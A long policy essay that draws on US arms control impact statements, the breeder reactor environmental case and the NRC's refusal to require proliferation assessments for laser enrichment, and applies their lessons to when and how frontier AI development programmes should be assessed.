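The cost thresholds roughly matched the Defense Department's definition of a major weapons system. They covered large, harmless purchases and missed cheap programmes that could be very dangerous. An ACDA official told Staats's auditors that a weapon's cost was unrelated to how much it harmed arms control. Some chemical and biological weapons, for example, could be inexpensive to develop. Nuclear weapons had no cost threshold, so only non-nuclear programmes could be missed this way.

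The thresholds also gave departments a reason to split programmes. A new weapon costing $300 million over ten years, at $30 million a year, would need a statement because the total is above $250 million. If the department split the work into two programmes of $150 million each, neither would need one. The auditors found no deliberate splitting, but officials chose programmes by budget line, so the way accountants had divided the work could affect what anyone analysed.

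Assessing each programme separately also hid weapons' combined effects. The auditors pointed out that a weapon's effect on arms control could depend heavily on what else the military deployed and when. Congress later allowed one statement to cover a group of related programmes.

The House committee that wrote the third condition wanted statements on "seminal" ideas, including new weapons concepts still in research, however little they cost. ACDA could propose such a programme, but the NSC had to agree that its impact was significant. In the first two rounds, Congress received no statements under this condition. ACDA refused to tell the auditors which programmes it had considered, so they could not tell whether it had proposed too few or the NSC had turned them down.

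### Civilian technology and early research

Officials also argued about the phrase "systems or technology" in the third condition. The Defense Department and the agency that developed nuclear warheads took this to mean weapons systems or weapons technology. ACDA thought it covered any technology that might affect arms control. That reading would have included laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium that could supply either power stations or bombs.

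In February 1978 the Department of Justice's opinion *Arms Control and Disarmament Act (22 U.S.C. § 2576)* (1978) rejected ACDA's reading of the law. The department's lawyers concluded that Congress had meant only defence programmes, so ACDA could not demand a statement on a civilian project such as the breeder reactor, which produces plutonium as well as power. Six months later Congress changed the law's wording to "technology with potential military application or weapons systems" in *Public Law 95-338* (1978). The NSC still had to agree to each statement.

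The nuclear agency's own *Uranium Laser Isotope Separation and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* examined how laser enrichment might help weapons spread, so the restriction did not reflect a lack of material to analyse. The agency wrote the paper outside the impact-statement process, at the request of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

Intelligence programmes also stayed out of the assessment process. Satellites matter to arms control because countries use them to check whether others are keeping agreements. The CIA director's staff told him it was uncertain whether the law covered such systems and suggested he try to keep them out. Turner (1977), in *Letter to the Honorable Paul C. Warnke from Stansfield Turner*, then told ACDA's director that Congress had "no intention" of covering them. He offered to report relevant changes to ACDA instead, though Congress would not necessarily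 have been informed.

Research raised a separate argument about timing. Defence officials wanted to exempt most research, especially when nobody had yet thought of an application. ACDA wanted to comment while it could still influence the design. The House committee had asked for analysis of far-reaching new ideas but had also said that it did not want to burden exploratory research, so both sides could quote it. Staats thought that analysing some very early research might be unproductive, but opposed excluding all of it, because harmful features are often harder to remove once designers have settled on them. The 1979 budget contained 24 items of conceptual research that met the law's cost or nuclear conditions. (Environmental law has a test for deciding when research needs an assessment.)

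### Why officials wrote so little

In the first round, the departments seeking funding drafted the statements. ACDA had accepted this because it relied on the Defense Department for information and did not want to criticise it openly. A defence official complained that Congress had "asked us to shoot ourselves in the foot". Other officials admitted that they disclosed as little as possible, since critics might use the statements to attack their programmes.

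Having ACDA write the statements independently from the start would probably not have been enough to fix them. The auditors compared ten of ACDA's internal analyses with the second-round statements that officials had based on them. ACDA's versions were longer and more detailed, but they contained little extra analysis, and only a few mentioned additional disadvantages. The auditors cautioned that ACDA might have written differently for Congress.

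Nobody had agreed on what a good statement should contain. The agencies settled on three broad criteria: the weapon's effect on international negotiations, its consistency with US policy, and its compliance with existing agreements. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) drew up more specific questions but never formally adopted them. They included whether a weapon would make a crisis less stable or make it harder to verify how many weapons a country had deployed.

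The Defense Department also insisted that "negotiations" meant talks already under way. ACDA and the NSC staff wanted to include future talks that a weapon might help or prevent, but the department's view seems to have prevailed in the first two rounds. This narrower definition made it easier to overlook the effects of a weapon that other countries might copy years later.

In the unclassified version of the statement on the air-launched cruise missile, for example, officials wrote that the missile complied with every current US obligation, partly because the main US-Soviet agreement did not cover weapons carried by bombers. They conceded that a limit on the missile's range would be hard to verify. They also described cruise missiles as an area in which American technology could offset Soviet numbers, but did not estimate how long that advantage would last.

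The process took a lot of staff time for such short documents. ACDA's director testified that his staff had spent 6,400 hours on the second round, much of it defending the agency's interpretation of the law. That averages nearly 250 hours for each of the 26 statements.

The law may also have made ACDA less well informed. Defence officials who used to answer questions by telephone began asking for meetings at which ACDA staff had to explain what they wanted and why. Officials sometimes let ACDA analysts read a document but not take notes. The evidence is mixed, because one defence official thought that the law had given his department more reason to share information. If the department did become more guarded, its staff helped to fulfil one of the White House's 1975 predictions.

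ACDA could appeal when the department refused it information, but it rarely did. It cared more about getting information for international negotiations and did not want to put that access at risk. Its limited funding also weakened its position. Congress authorised $18.4 million for the whole agency in 1979, less than a tenth of what a single conventional weapons programme had to cost before it needed a statement.

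### No court could enforce the duty

The law barred courts from ordering officials to write a statement and from reviewing whether a statement was adequate. The administration had feared that lawsuits would delay important weapons, and this clause prevented such delays. It also meant that only Congress could penalise an agency for ignoring the law.

Congress could refuse the money, but it used this power sparingly. By the time committees complained about the first statements and asked officials to redo them, Congress had already authorised the budget. In 1978 Congress tightened the wording so that officials could not request money without a statement, but it kept the clause about courts.

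At least one bill would have gone further. According to Voteview's *95th Congress > House > Vote 984*, a bill for the 1979 budget would have barred spending on a nuclear warhead for the Navy's SM-2 missile until Congress received a statement about the warhead. This would have given the programme's sponsor a strong reason to produce a statement, although a short and evasive one might have satisfied the condition.

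### Did a statement ever change a programme?

The neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to kill mainly through radiation, comes closest to being an example. The United States planned to build it as a warhead for the Lance missile and as an eight-inch artillery shell. In April 1978, President Carter postponed production and said that Soviet restraint would influence his final decision (Carter, 1978, *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President*). In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Neutron Bomb*, Senator John Heinz connected the debate to the requirement for impact statements, which he said Congress had introduced to avoid acting rashly.

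But a newspaper story started that debate, although officials had already submitted a statement on the warhead for the eight-inch shell by January 1977. According to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Carter and the Neutron Bomb*, the new Carter administration did not know that the radiation weapon was in the budget it sent to Congress until a Washington Post reporter noticed it. The newspaper story alerted people to an important programme while they could still debate it, as Congress had wanted the statements to do.

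There is little other evidence of influence. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Disarmament Act (1961) and Amendments* says ACDA's various reports to Congress sometimes influenced national policy, but does not identify any impact statement that changed a weapon. An NSC staff member thought the process gave officials a last chance to raise neglected issues. Some changes might have happened privately before anyone wrote a statement, and the public record would not show them.

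### Repeal, and the case for trying again

The statements continued for years after the GAO reviews. The Congressional Record's *Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* lists one set reaching Congress in February 1986, and the Record's index for the next year lists another in April 1987. In January 1994, a senator quoted ACDA's inspector general on the agency's wider failings (*ACDA's Troubled Past and Future*, Congressional Record, 1994). Congress abolished the requirement three months later.

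Under the U.S. Code's *Arms control information* section, agencies proposing such weapons programmes must still give details to the Secretary of State, who took over this role from ACDA's director. The threshold is still $250 million, although consumer prices have risen roughly sixfold since 1975.

David Koplow's *Un-Repeal* (Michigan Journal of Environmental & Administrative Law, 2022) calls the arms control statements a "conspicuous failure" that used enormous bureaucratic resources and hardly ever changed an outcome. He compares them with environmental impact statements, which Congress used as the model. US agencies have had to write these since 1970 for major projects that could significantly affect the environment. They quickly became routine, and state governments and other countries adopted them.

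Agencies usually write environmental statements about their own projects, so the arms control statements can't have failed only because sponsors drafted them. A more promising explanation is that citizens can sue over an inadequate environmental statement. But environmental statements are also usually public, and people who live near a planned road have a strong reason to read them. Much of the information about weapons was secret, and fewer outsiders had the expertise to challenge it.

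Koplow wants to revive the arms control statements in a modified form. He argues that they could encourage more systematic analysis of weapons, treat arms control as part of national security, and give Congress and the public better information in time to use it. After 1977, Congress widened the law and the administration changed who wrote the drafts, yet the statements kept their reputation as a meaningless exercise, which is a reason to doubt that a revival would work. But none of these changes let anyone outside the government enforce the duty, so the American experience does not show how an enforceable version would have worked.

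### Which problems would recur with AI?

A cost threshold would probably work even worse for AI than it did for weapons. The finalists in DARPA's contest each had only $135,000 of computing and model credit, far below the $250 million threshold. Larger developers could easily split their spending. One that spends $200 million on pre-training and $100 million on reinforcement learning could treat them as two projects, each under the threshold. It might do this without intending to avoid an assessment, since the two stages are already separate.

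Inflation gradually brought more weapons programmes above the old limits, whereas a fixed limit for AI covers less and less because training keeps getting cheaper. If a capability costs $1 billion to train today and the cost falls by a factor of three each year, a new developer could build it for under $250 million after about 15 months. With a tenfold annual fall, it would take about seven months.

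The argument over civilian technology would also be harder to settle. A rule limited to weapons technology would have missed a general-purpose model such as Mythos Preview. The wording Congress adopted in 1978 covered any technology with a potential military application, so it would have included Mythos Preview, but also nearly every other large language model. Officials would then have had to decide which models deserved a serious analysis.

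AI companies have the same reason as the Defense Department to write as little as possible. If a company predicted that extortion gangs would have its model's hacking skills within eight months, regulators, rivals and people suing the company could quote it. A government testing centre could check the company's work, but if it depended on companies for voluntary early access to their models, it would have ACDA's problem. If it criticised a company's assessment, it might lose the access it needed for its other work.

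Agreeing on what to examine should be easier for AI than it was for weapons. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had to judge whether a missile would make a crisis less stable, which nobody could measure directly, whereas AI assessors can forecast test results. Companies might still avoid making such forecasts unless somebody required them to.

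## How early in a research programme should the assessment be made?

The first assessment should come before the funder commits the money, with a short update before each later step that would be hard to reverse. No single date works because assessors know little about a technology's effects while it is still easy to change, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. A US appeals court faced this problem in 1973, in a lawsuit over a nuclear research programme that cost about $100 million a year, and answered with a four-part test. Later rulings removed much of the test's legal force, and AI development moves too fast for some of it, but most of the reasoning is still useful.

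### The breeder reactor case

A breeder reactor makes more nuclear fuel than it consumes. It turns the common form of uranium, which ordinary reactors can barely use, into plutonium, which can fuel other reactors or nuclear bombs. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that then ran American nuclear research, had built small experimental breeders in the 1950s. In 1971 President Nixon promised a successful demonstration by 1980. The AEC expected the government to spend over $2 billion on the programme and predicted that by 2000 breeders would have as much generating capacity as all the country's power stations had in the early 1970s.

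The Atomic Energy Commission accepted that each large test reactor needed an environmental impact statement under the National Environmental Policy Act. The Scientists' Institute for Public Information, a group that explained scientific questions to the public, sued for a statement on the whole programme.

The group lost at first. In *Scientists' Institute for Public Information v. Atomic Energy Commission*, Hart (1972) ruled that the programme was still research, that nobody could be certain breeders would ever be economic, and that no statement was due until the AEC was about to build a demonstration plant. On appeal, the AEC argued that the law covered only particular facilities, and that even if it covered programmes, the effects of this one were so remote that describing them would mean looking "into the crystal ball".

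The appeals court disagreed. In *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (Wright, 1973), Judge J. Skelly Wright argued that once a technology is commercially feasible, the investment in it "acts to compel" its application. This can happen even when everyone is rational. Suppose a technology costs $2 billion to develop, then brings $3 billion of benefits and does $2 billion of environmental damage. It would lose $1 billion overall, so nobody should develop it. But after development, the $2 billion has already been spent, and using the technology brings $1 billion more benefit than damage. An agency that waits until then to consider the damage will approve a technology that it should never have developed.

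Wright also pointed out that spending on this breeder would leave the country with fewer technologies to choose from when it needed new power stations. The AEC admitted that its commitment to the breeder had slowed work on other designs.

Electricity companies, rather than the AEC, would build most of the reactors. Wright thought this made no difference, because developing the technology would allow those companies to affect the environment, much as granting them a permit would. The same reasoning supports diffusion assessments.

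### The four-part test

The trial judge had described the timing problem by imagining a chain of events. It starts with E = mc², when nobody needs an impact statement, and ends with a thousand breeders all over the country, when a statement is long overdue. Wright thought that a statement written near the beginning might contain only "uninformative generalities", while one written near the end would be thorough, accurate and of little use. He told agencies to weigh four questions:

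1. How likely is the technology to become commercially feasible, and how soon?
2. How much meaningful information is there now about its effects, the alternatives and their effects?
3. How far is the programme making commitments that nobody can reverse, and ruling out other options?
4. How severe would the environmental effects be if the technology succeeded?

For the breeder, all four answers favoured writing a statement immediately. The AEC had a detailed schedule up to 1980, and its officials were confident of success. It had estimated how much radioactive waste one commercial plant would produce and how many plants there would be through 2000, so it could work out the total. It was spending over $100 million a year. It expected the programme to produce 600,000 cubic feet of highly radioactive waste by 2000, which would stay dangerous for hundreds of years.

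Wright's answer to the crystal-ball argument is the most useful part of this reasoning. The AEC had already given Congress forecasts of the programme's costs and benefits that ran beyond 2000. Wright reasoned that if those forecasts were good enough to justify the spending, similar forecasts of environmental harm would be good enough for planning.

Wright did not say how to weigh the four answers when they conflict, as they might when an agency knows almost nothing about a technology that could be catastrophic, or a great deal about one that is decades away. The court did not have to decide this because all four answers in this case supported the same conclusion.

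#### What the agency had to write

The court required the AEC to make reasonable forecasts from current knowledge, say what it did not know, and amend the statement as it learned more. It did not expect the AEC to describe the reactors of 2000 as precisely as a highway agency might predict traffic on a new road. A short and uncertain statement can satisfy the duty, so the common excuse that it is too early to predict a technology's effects does not justify waiting.

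An agency could still decide that it was too early for a statement, but it had to give its reasons in writing. These would show that officials had considered the question, and would give a court something specific to review. Wright suggested that agencies running long research programmes should reconsider the question regularly, perhaps every year. Environmental Law Reporter's *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973) suggested that as courts became stricter, agencies might find it easier to write the statement than to defend a decision not to.

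The AEC also could not use a programme statement to avoid writing statements on individual reactors. It could put both analyses in one document, but Wright thought separate documents made more sense because they would cover different issues and have different readers.

The AEC continued the programme while it wrote the statement. The Scientists' Institute had not asked the court to halt the work, and the court did not order a halt.

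### What happened to the statement and the programme

The AEC issued a draft in March 1974 and a proposed final version the following January. By then Congress had split the agency in two, and one of its successors, the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), had taken over the breeder programme. ERDA's *Final environmental statement, Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactor Program. Volume 1* (1975) came out in December, about 30 months after the court's ruling.

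The statement gave critics a detailed forecast to attack. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *A Look at the Present Status of the Breeder Reactor Program* (1975), the Environmental Protection Agency, congressional auditors, the Rand Corporation and an environmental group concluded that the AEC's assumptions exaggerated the benefits. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, expected electricity demand in 2020 to be 28% to 33% lower than the AEC did. ERDA soon made a much more cautious forecast of the number of breeders.

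| Source | Commercial breeders expected in the United States |
|---|---|
| AEC's original timetable | 400 by 2000 |
| ERDA, 1975 | Between 0 and 80 by 2000 |
| Department of Energy, 1982 | Possible deployment early in the 21st century |
| What happened | None by 2000 |

The criticism may have contributed to that change, but ERDA had other reasons for caution. The budget for the programme's main test facility had grown from $87 million to $933 million, and the expected cost of its demonstration plant, at Clinch River in Tennessee, had risen from $700 million to $1.77 billion in three years.

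#### Proliferation

The environmental review paid more attention to thieves than to other countries. Critics of the AEC's statement warned that ten pounds of plutonium, a thousandth of what one breeder would produce in a year, was enough for a bomb. The Department of Energy, which had replaced ERDA, updated the statement in *Final Environmental Impact Statement, Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactor Program* (U.S. Department of Energy, 1982) and grouped the environmental issues under reactor safety, safeguards, waste and health. The opening of the safeguards chapter concentrates on terrorists, armed attacks and the protection of sites. The department refused to estimate the probability of a successful attack because it thought the figure would mislead readers.

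If other countries built or bought breeders, they would hold fresh fuel containing plutonium that they could turn into weapons within days. Guards and sensors at American sites would not prevent this, and none of the four headings covered it. Yet this concern changed the programme. In April 1977 the Carter administration put off any commitment to plutonium-based nuclear technology and proposed cancelling Clinch River. GAO's *Nuclear Reactor Options To Reduce the Risk of Proliferation* (1979) attributes the breeder's lower priority mainly to proliferation concerns. The government began a separate study of which reactors would best resist proliferation.

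An early assessment can therefore be well timed and still focus on the wrong harm. AI companies' current policies, which focus on capability tests and security, carry the same risk.

#### Did the investment compel anything?

Congress kept funding Clinch River despite Carter's objections, and President Reagan revived the project in 1981. By May 1982 the design was about 90% complete, and the government had received or ordered about $600 million of equipment. But in 1983 Congress refused further funding, largely because of the cost, and the plant was never built.

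Even a large investment did not force the country to use breeders, which is some evidence against a strong reading of Wright's argument. But he was describing what happens once a technology is commercially feasible, and the breeder never was. The money does seem to have kept the project going for several years after a president tried to end it.

The forecasts turned out to be less reliable than the court had assumed. In 1982 the Department of Energy declined to repeat the cost-benefit analysis, partly because future costs and demand were too uncertain for the results to mean much. Judge Wright had used forecasts of this kind to show that the AEC could predict far enough ahead to write an environmental impact statement. He was still right to demand one, because the government was spending money on the assumption that the forecasts were correct.

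There is little sign that the statement itself redirected the programme. Golub (1974), in *NEPA Evaluation of Technological Research and Development Programs*, had already reported that critics doubted the environmental law could change an agency's basic mission. One critic thought agencies were only giving better explanations of what they had been doing all along. Golub hoped the breeder ruling would help by requiring analysis at the planning stage.

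### How later law narrowed the ruling

The Supreme Court rejected a nearly identical test three years later, in Kleppe v. Sierra Club (1976). Environmental groups wanted a statement on coal mining across the Northern Great Plains, although the government had no region-wide plan. The appeals court had used four questions modelled on Wright's to decide whether officials should start preparing one. The Supreme Court held that an agency need not have a statement ready until it makes a recommendation or report on an actual proposal, and that judges cannot use a balancing test to set an earlier deadline. It worried that such a test would leave agencies unsure of their duties and draw courts into their daily work.

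The breeder programme might have needed a statement even under this rule, since the AEC was carrying out a definite plan. But an agency that pays for research without formally proposing anything can now wait much longer before preparing one.

In Andrus v. Sierra Club (1979), the Supreme Court removed another basis for Wright's decision. He had treated the AEC's annual budget request as a proposal for legislation, which would need an impact statement. The Court held that funding requests do not need one. This seriously weakens environmental law as a model for diffusion assessments, which are meant to inform funding decisions.

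Part of Wright's approach survived for decades in regulations. In 1978 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality told agencies to prepare statements on research programmes for new technologies before the investment was likely to determine later development or restrict the alternatives. In 2023 Congress set a general limit of 150 pages and a two-year deadline for full statements. The breeder statement had taken longer than two years. In 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the council's regulations and left agencies to follow their own procedures.

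The most important recent change for questions of spread came in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County (2025). Federal officials had approved an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. The Supreme Court ruled that they did not have to analyse the drilling and refining that the railway might encourage, because those were separate projects that the officials did not regulate. It also told courts to defer much more to agencies on how far an analysis should go.

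Wright had held that the AEC must examine reactors that other organisations would build. A modern court could still distinguish his case from the railway case, because the breeder programme existed to encourage companies to build reactors. But an agency now has a much stronger argument for leaving out what third parties do, which would leave almost nothing to analyse in a diffusion assessment.

American environmental law generally doesn't apply to a company that trains a model with its own money. It is useful here as a source of ideas for a funder's own rules or for a new law. Either would have to state explicitly that assessors must consider third parties and that the duty to assess begins before funding.

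### Applying the test to automated AI research

Suppose a company wants $4 billion for a three-year programme to automate AI research. In the first year, its AI agents would run experiments that people had designed. In the second, they would design their own. By the third, they would do nearly all the research, including building their successors.

Wright's use of the AEC's own forecasts to judge how likely the technology was, and how soon it would arrive, transfers very well to AI. If a company tells investors that it will automate research in three years, it can't reasonably tell assessors that the prospect is too speculative to discuss. A confident business plan is a good reason to start an assessment, but the breeder reactor shows that it is weak evidence about when the system will work.

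Assessors should forecast when the agents will noticeably speed up the AI company's research, rather than when they will become commercially feasible. The company would use its own agents from the first year, perhaps without ever selling them, whereas an electricity company could not use a breeder reactor until somebody had finished building one.

Assessors could already test current agents on research tasks, study who has enough computing power to use them, and take as a starting point the four to ten months or so by which open-weight models have recently lagged the leading closed models. They could also predict that a stolen copy of an agent would help some actors much more than others, because a rival with 1% of the developer's computing power could run only about 1% as many experiments of the same size.

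Assessors could not repeat the AEC's multiplication of waste per plant by the number of plants, because the agents might make research twice as fast or hardly faster, depending on whether ideas or computing power were holding it back. The programme might also make existing evidence about how long capabilities take to spread obsolete. If followers obtained the agents and used them to catch up, a capability that would once have taken ten months to spread might take three. The breeder programme did not speed up the spread of plutonium-producing technology in this self-reinforcing way.

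**What is becoming irreversible?** The AEC's commitments grew over many years as it spent money and ordered equipment for one kind of reactor. The AI company could use its chips and data centres for other work, so the same spending would tie it down less. Its most important irreversible steps might be finishing a training run, which leaves weights that can be stolen, and showing rivals that automated research works. These steps might cost little and happen within days, so an assessor who judged commitment by the budget would miss them.

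The effects of automated research could be very severe, since it might speed up every other dangerous capability. If several developers are trying to automate research, each could claim that its own work adds little, as each finalist in DARPA's contest could have. Assessors should therefore use the total severity of the effects to decide whether an assessment is needed, and the counterfactual effect of the company's own work to decide what the company should do.

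#### When development takes months

The clearest problem with applying the test to AI is speed. Wright assumed there would be a period when agencies knew enough to write something useful and could still change course. For the breeder reactor, that period lasted years, so a statement that took 30 months could still matter. At recent rates, open-weight models could catch up with the frontier at least three times in 30 months.

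Annual reviews would also be too rare. Suppose a training run lasts four months and the company reviews its programme once a year, on a date unrelated to the run. A review would fall during the run only one time in three (4/12). Otherwise, the company would start and finish training without anyone reconsidering the assessment.

It would be better to tie the updates to events. The company could write the first assessment while it is raising the money, and update it before starting a large training run, before letting the resulting agents work on their successors, and before giving outsiders access. Each update would need to cover only what had changed, so a few pages might be enough. Naming the events in advance would also avoid the uncertainty that worried the Supreme Court in Kleppe, since nobody would have to weigh four factors to find out whether an update was due.

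If the company thought an update was unnecessary, it could follow Wright's rule and explain why in writing. For example, it might show that a planned run would use the same methods as the last one, with only slightly more computing power, and that no rival had moved closer in the meantime.

Some changes will not coincide with any of these events. The company might improve its agents through dozens of small adjustments, none of which looks like a decision to automate research. It could therefore also require an update when the agents pass a chosen test, such as completing a week-long research project unaided, and at least every three months. A four-month training run would then always include at least one review.

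## Can one assessment of a programme replace one for each project?

One assessment can cover what the projects have in common, but somebody still has to examine how each project differs. Sharing the common part avoids a lot of repetition, since the extortion gangs, hospitals and governments that want one of a company's AI models will mostly want the others too. But officials may approve a project because of somebody else's earlier assessment, even though it covered a different question. This seems to have happened in 2013, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused to require proliferation assessments for plants that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel.

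### The laser enrichment petition

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that reactors and bombs depend on. Reactor fuel usually contains 3% or 4%, and a weapon needs 90% or more. Today's commercial plants raise the proportion by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. The Australian company Silex Systems invented a process called SILEX, which uses lasers tuned to affect only the molecules that contain uranium-235, so that a plant can separate them from the rest.

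Francis Slakey of the American Physical Society, a physicists' association, said SILEX was up to 16 times more efficient than centrifuges at this separation, according to Physics Today's *APS questions new uranium enrichment technology* (2012). He and others worried that a more efficient process would fit into a smaller building, which a government could hide more easily.

GE Hitachi's subsidiary Global Laser Enrichment (GLE) had applied to build a SILEX plant in Wilmington, North Carolina. In November 2010 Slakey petitioned the NRC on the society's behalf to make every applicant for an enrichment or reprocessing plant submit a proliferation assessment. NRC's *Francis Slakey on Behalf of the American Physical Society; Receipt of Petition* (2010) lists three questions that he thought an assessment had to answer:

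- Could someone easily alter the design to divert nuclear material?
- Could someone build and run such a plant without anyone detecting it?
- Does the plant need unusual components, so that governments could track who buys them?

The NRC licensed the Wilmington plant in September 2012, before it had ruled on the petition. It announced its refusal the following May and published its reasons in June in *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013). Nearly 2,400 people and groups had commented, most of them with identical emails in support, and only two letters opposed the petition.

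#### Who knows enough to write an assessment?

The NRC argued that a company's assessment would have little value because the company has no access to intelligence about who is trying to obtain enrichment technology. The State Department and other agencies have that information and already use it to assess sensitive technologies.

This is a good reason not to leave the whole assessment to the company. But two of Slakey's three questions are mainly about the design, which the company knows better than any intelligence agency. Slakey partly answered the question about components when he told Physics Today that the carbon dioxide lasers in SILEX were easy to buy, but that only about half a dozen manufacturers in the world could make the high-vacuum parts. A government that knew this could ask those manufacturers to report unusual orders. The NRC replied that it already learned about such components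 from other agencies and from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls.

The intelligence objection also doesn't apply if a government agency writes the assessment. Von Hippel (2011), a Princeton professor, urged the NRC to assess new enrichment technologies itself and weigh the findings heavily in its licensing decisions. Another commenter pointed out that the Department of Energy had already assessed some of its own domestic projects in this way. In 1999, for example, it examined three technical and four policy factors before deciding how to treat a stock of spent reactor fuel. The NRC answered that a licensing case was the wrong place to set national policy and that it should not spend resources on questions other agencies were handling.

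GE Hitachi had commissioned an outside assessment of SILEX, which the petitioners cited as proof that a company could produce one without leaking secrets, delaying the project or adding much to its cost. According to James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the document was seven pages long and three of those pages were biographies of the reviewers, so it is weak evidence about the cost of a thorough assessment.

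According to a company spokeswoman, the reviewers concluded that a SILEX plant would pose no greater proliferation risk than a centrifuge plant and that the technology was well beyond the reach of countries hoping to build nuclear weapons. Theirs is the only known proliferation assessment of the plant, but GE Hitachi did not publish it because it contained proprietary information. The company also left it out of the licence application, and the NRC did not consider it when deciding whether to license the plant.

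#### Do security rules already cover the risk?

The NRC also argued that its rules already dealt with proliferation. Licensees must protect classified information, guard and account for nuclear material, and obey export controls. NRC staff inspect enrichment companies every year to check how they protect secrets. The NRC called these rules a "tapestry of protection" and said the petitioners had not identified a gap in them.

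The petitioners complained that the relevant facts were scattered through a long application and that nobody put them together. The commissioners seem to have partly agreed. In *Staff Requirements* (Bavol, 2013), they approved the refusal but told staff to explain more clearly how the NRC considers proliferation as a whole. They also asked staff to say what "proliferation" meant in the NRC's work, since its regulations and guidance seldom used the word and never defined it.

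The commissioners also wanted guidance for future applicants and suggested that the petition's questions might be useful to companies designing a plant. They told staff to review the rules periodically in case an unfamiliar technology required changes. Allison Macfarlane, the NRC's chair, thought the system was strong but called for "a more comprehensive strategy" for assessing new technologies, according to the Arms Control Association's *NRC Nixes Bid for Proliferation Reviews*. After the refusal, APS (2013) urged companies to commission independent assessments voluntarily.

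The dispute over the size of laser plants shows what can go wrong when nobody puts the facts together. The NRC denied that such plants would be hard to find. The Wilmington plant would occupy nearly 100 acres, with a main building of about 600,000 square feet, and would use about as much energy as a centrifuge plant.

But a country that wanted a bomb would not need to copy the whole plant. Acton gave the example of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who took centrifuge technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan. Khan's plant had 3,000 centrifuges and was less than a hundredth the size of a modern commercial plant. If a secret laser plant were scaled down by the same proportion, its main building would cover about 6,000 square feet, roughly the size of a small supermarket. This is only an illustration, because nobody outside the project could say how well SILEX would work on that scale or how easily it could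 produce weapons-grade uranium. An assessment of the technology should have answered both questions.

The NRC's rules also can't prevent other countries from developing laser enrichment without stolen information. Acton expected them to try to reproduce the technology even if nothing leaked from the American plant.

#### Would success attract imitators?

The petitioners argued that a plant's commercial success might make other countries want the technology. The NRC said it did not consider whether a licence showed a technology to be feasible. It added, reasonably, that a country's interest in enrichment also depends on its politics, expertise, money and international obligations.

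The NRC likewise declined to consider what would happen if it refused a licence. It accepted that the technology might then go to a foreign developer, which could affect the risk of proliferation, but said this could not influence a licensing decision. An assessment that included both points might well have supported the plant, because American controls could be stricter than those of the country that developed the process instead.

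### Had the government already assessed it?

The NRC's claim that licence-by-licence assessments would add nothing relied heavily on other agencies' work. The NRC said that the government had considered the proliferation risks of SILEX before GLE applied for a licence, and cited a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement from 1999.

The law requires such a statement when the United States makes an agreement to share nuclear technology with another country. In the 1990s, an American company had agreed to develop SILEX with Silex Systems, and the work might have involved sending controlled American technology to Australia, which a 1979 agreement between the two countries did not allow. In *Message to the Congress Transmitting the Australia-United States Peaceful Nuclear Technology Transfer*, Clinton (1999) therefore presented a new agreement and the assessment statement, and promised a classified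 annex. The NRC described the statement as supporting the transfer of SILEX from Australia to the United States, but the agreement allowed transfers in both directions.

The statement was relevant to the Wilmington plant. The State Department prepared it with help from other agencies, including the NRC, and had the intelligence that GE Hitachi lacked. Clinton also told Congress that the American company might use SILEX to sell reactor fuel if the process proved commercially viable.

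But the statement's main purpose was to establish whether the agreement had adequate safeguards and whether the recipient might put American help to military use. The NRC needed to know how a full-size commercial plant might affect other countries. Elsewhere in the refusal, the NRC acknowledged that the statement "does not address the domestic licensing actions of the NRC".

The statement was also 13 years old when the NRC issued the licence. In 1999 nobody knew whether SILEX would be commercially viable. By 2012 a different company was developing it, and there was a detailed plant design to examine. Another assessment statement accompanied a general nuclear agreement with Australia in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Australia Civilian Nuclear Cooperation*, but the NRC relied on the one from 1999.

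#### A warning that nobody followed up

The 1999 statement even contained a warning that supported the petitioners. It predicted that "success with SILEX would renew interest in laser enrichment", including among people looking for an easier way to make material for weapons. A joint letter from POGO, a Washington watchdog group, and other organisations and experts quotes the warning.

In 1999 officials raised the question of how serious this effect would be, but they could not answer it because SILEX had not succeeded yet. In 2012 the NRC had a much better idea of what success would look like, but it did not regard the effect as part of its job and never took up the question.

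The *Agreement for Cooperation between Australia and the United States of America* limited work in Australia to research and development. Clinton explained that the United States would treat any change to that limit as a new agreement, which would go to Congress again. A commercial SILEX plant in Australia would therefore have led to a new assessment statement, while one in North Carolina needed only a licence.

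#### Technology developed entirely in the United States

The law does not require an assessment statement for a process that Americans develop at home, because no agreement with another country is necessary. Inventors have to report a relevant discovery to the Department of Energy unless they have filed a patent application. The department then tells them which information is secret and how to protect it. The NRC was confident that these restrictions dealt adequately with proliferation. But deciding what to keep secret doesn't require anyone to estimate who else could work out the process or how soon.

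LIS Technologies, a company in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, is developing another kind of laser enrichment, called CRISLA, according to R&D World's *New uranium enrichment method could solve the scaling problem*. The 1999 agreement covers only "the particular process" that Silex Systems invented, so the assessment of that agreement cannot replace an assessment of CRISLA.

A 1978 law provides a precedent for a broader assessment. According to the DOE's *U.S. Department of Energy First Annual Report on Nuclear Non-Proliferation*, the law required the department to analyse the proliferation implications of advanced enrichment and reprocessing techniques in its annual report. Congress was to get a full version with classified information and an unclassified summary. Such an analysis could cover both American and foreign inventions, and annual updates would have kept it much more current than a statement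 from 1999.

### Laser enrichment since 2012

The company never built the Wilmington plant. NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment (GLE)* records that GLE gave up the licence in January 2021, as GE Hitachi was handing over the company to Silex Systems and the Canadian uranium company Cameco. Silex now owns 51%. GLE kept its test equipment in Wilmington running and applied in 2025 to build a plant in Paducah, Kentucky.

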